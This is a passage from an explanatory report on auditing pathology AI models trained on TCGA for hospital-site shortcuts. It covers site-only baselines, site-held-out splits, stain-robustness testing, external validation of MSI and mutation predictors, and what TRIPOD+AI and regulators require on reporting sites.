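3. Train and test the model twice, once with patients divided at random and once with sites kept apart.
4. Calculate the AUROC within sites, and check whether the model often misclassifies patients who differ from the majority at their site, as in the test on the University of Chicago's slides.
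5. Test the finished model at several new hospitals and report each one separately.

Each result supports a limited conclusion:

| Result | What a reader may believe |
|---|---|
| The label is about equally common at every site | Recognising the site is little help with this label |
| The site-only baseline scores about as well as the model | The model's score is no evidence that it reads the tissue |
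| The score holds when sites are kept apart | The model doesn't need slides from the test hospitals |
| The score falls when sites are kept apart | The reported figure was too high for new hospitals, because of a shortcut, unfamiliar stains or both |
| The score is about 0.5 within sites | The overall score came from differences between sites |
| The score is good within each of several new sites | The model detects the disease or something that accompanies it widely |

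The site-only baseline is the easiest of these checks to run because it needs no images. It would have revealed the pancreatic network's problem before any training. For microsatellite instability, by contrast, Özkan Vardar and Vardar's site-only classifier scored far below their image model.

Baselines can include other facts that doctors already have. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* compared an image model for colorectal cancer with one that used only the patient's age and sex, the organ, and the side of the bowel where the tumour grew. The simpler model predicted NRAS and PIK3CA mutations about as well as the image model.

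*Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* (2026) trained a network on TCGA to estimate a tumour's mix of mutational signatures, the patterns of mutations that causes such as tobacco smoke leave in DNA. On CPTAC, a dataset outside TCGA, the median similarity between the predicted and actual mixes was 0.65 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper takes this as a sign that the network learned a real link between tissue and genes. But within TCGA, the tumour type alone was nearly enough to predict the mix for the two main lung cancers and clear cell kidney cancer, so for those cancers the network may mostly be recognising the type.

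Splitting the data by hospital cannot expose such a cue, so an audit should also test the model within groups of similar cases, such as high-grade tumours, as in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026).

Recolouring the test slides is a useful extra check because it changes the stain but not the tissue. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* recoloured slides from SurGen, a colorectal cancer collection outside TCGA. Only 10 of the 306 models for predicting microsatellite instability had an AUROC above 0.90 that varied by less than 0.03 across the versions of the slides. The more accurate models tended to be slightly more stable, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), so a high score at one new hospital doesn't guarantee a similar score at the next. The protocol recommends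 that a hospital measure the range of staining on its own slides and test a model across that range before using it.

### Which biomarkers held up outside TCGA?

Prediction of microsatellite instability (MSI) in colorectal cancer has held up in a test on new patients and scanners. The company Owkin trained a tool called MSIntuit on TCGA. In *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (2023), Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, many of them Owkin employees, tested it on 600 consecutive patients. They scanned every slide on two machines, neither of which had produced the training images. The AUROC was 0.88 on both.

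The slides appear to come from a single French pathology group, Medipath. If so, differences between TCGA's hospitals can't explain the result. The study also used consecutive patients rather than hand-picking clear cases.

Other teams have found similar results elsewhere. The 300 SurGen models trained on TCGA had median AUROCs of 0.856 to 0.881, depending on the foundation model. In stomach cancer, *A multi-task deep learning framework for simultaneous prediction of microsatellite instability* reports a fall from 0.828 on public data to 0.78 among 121 patients at another centre. These results suggest that tissue slides carry signs of microsatellite instability that a network can learn from TCGA and detect in patients at new hospitals.

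This doesn't show that a network can replace the laboratory test. Saillard and colleagues set MSIntuit's threshold to miss very few cases, and it caught 96% to 98% of unstable tumours. It ruled out instability in only 46% to 47% of the patients who didn't have it, and the rest would still need the standard test.

The threshold also had to be set locally. An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a new scanner raises every score by 0.2, but a fixed threshold would then classify many patients differently. Saillard and colleagues used 30 patients known to have unstable tumours to choose a threshold for each scanner, then tested the tool on the remaining patients. Their figures for missed and cleared patients therefore apply to hospitals that choose their threshold the same way.

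Predictions of many mutations have done worse. *Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* trained a predictor for ten genes on TCGA. Its AUROC was above 0.8 for six genes on TCGA's test slides, but for none on CPTAC. Performance on CPTAC was still better than chance, so some of what the predictor learned carries over to other data. The decline suggests that the TCGA scores were too high to expect in new settings, but it doesn't show that the site caused all of it, because CPTAC also differs in its patients and protocols.

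Saldanha and colleagues trained on TCGA and tested on CPTAC for seven cancer types, and their results varied greatly by gene:

| Cancer | Result on CPTAC |
|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | IDH1 mutations: 0.84 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | EGFR mutations: 0.76 |
| Breast | TP53 mutations: 0.72 |
| Endometrial | 13 of 43 genes reached 0.60, and 6 of those reached 0.70 |
| Squamous lung | Best gene, RB1: 0.61 |

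The claim that mutations are predictable from slides is therefore too broad to test, and each gene needs its own evidence in each cancer. Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models, used with caution, can help decide who needs a molecular test but can't yet replace it.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask about sites

Journals and researchers use TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of 27 main items, to decide what a study of a medical prediction model should report. Several of the items that Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) set out in *TRIPOD+AI statement* concern sites:

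| Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 6a | The number and location of the centres |
| 12d | Whether and how they measured differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals |
| 16 | Differences between the training and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors |
| 20b | Patients' characteristics and the number of outcomes for each data source or setting, where applicable |
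| 20c | How the distribution of important variables in the test data compares with the training data |
| 23b | Differences in performance between clusters, "if examined" |

A careful TCGA study that followed the checklist would give readers much of what they need for the audit. But Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers how to report a study and doesn't prescribe how to do one. A team could mix sites across its folds, never calculate a result within a site, and still comply by describing what it did. The checklist's glossary rules out overlap in participants between training and test data, but not overlap in hospitals. A team could also treat TCGA as one data source under the checklist, in which case item 20b wouldn't reveal that most of the positive patients came from two sites.

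Zhang and colleagues propose stricter rules for benchmarks. They want part of each benchmark to stay private so that nobody can train on it. Developers would also list every dataset used to train a model, including the one used to pretrain its image network, and publish the case and site overlap with each benchmark. If there is any overlap, they would report accuracy separately for clean and contaminated patients.

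In 2021, the US, Canadian and British medical device regulators issued joint principles for machine learning. Under these principles, developers should consider site, along with patients and data acquisition, when they make test data independent of training data. The principles don't specify how to split the data or a minimum number of hospitals.

MSIntuit carries the European CE-IVD mark for diagnostic tests, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. Regulatory approval is separate from this kind of evidence, though. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification* cautions that MSIntuit's test on 600 patients doesn't by itself establish regulatory approval or that the tool will work on other platforms. The mark also doesn't show how the tool will perform on a particular hospital's slides, which the hospital can find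 out only by testing it there.
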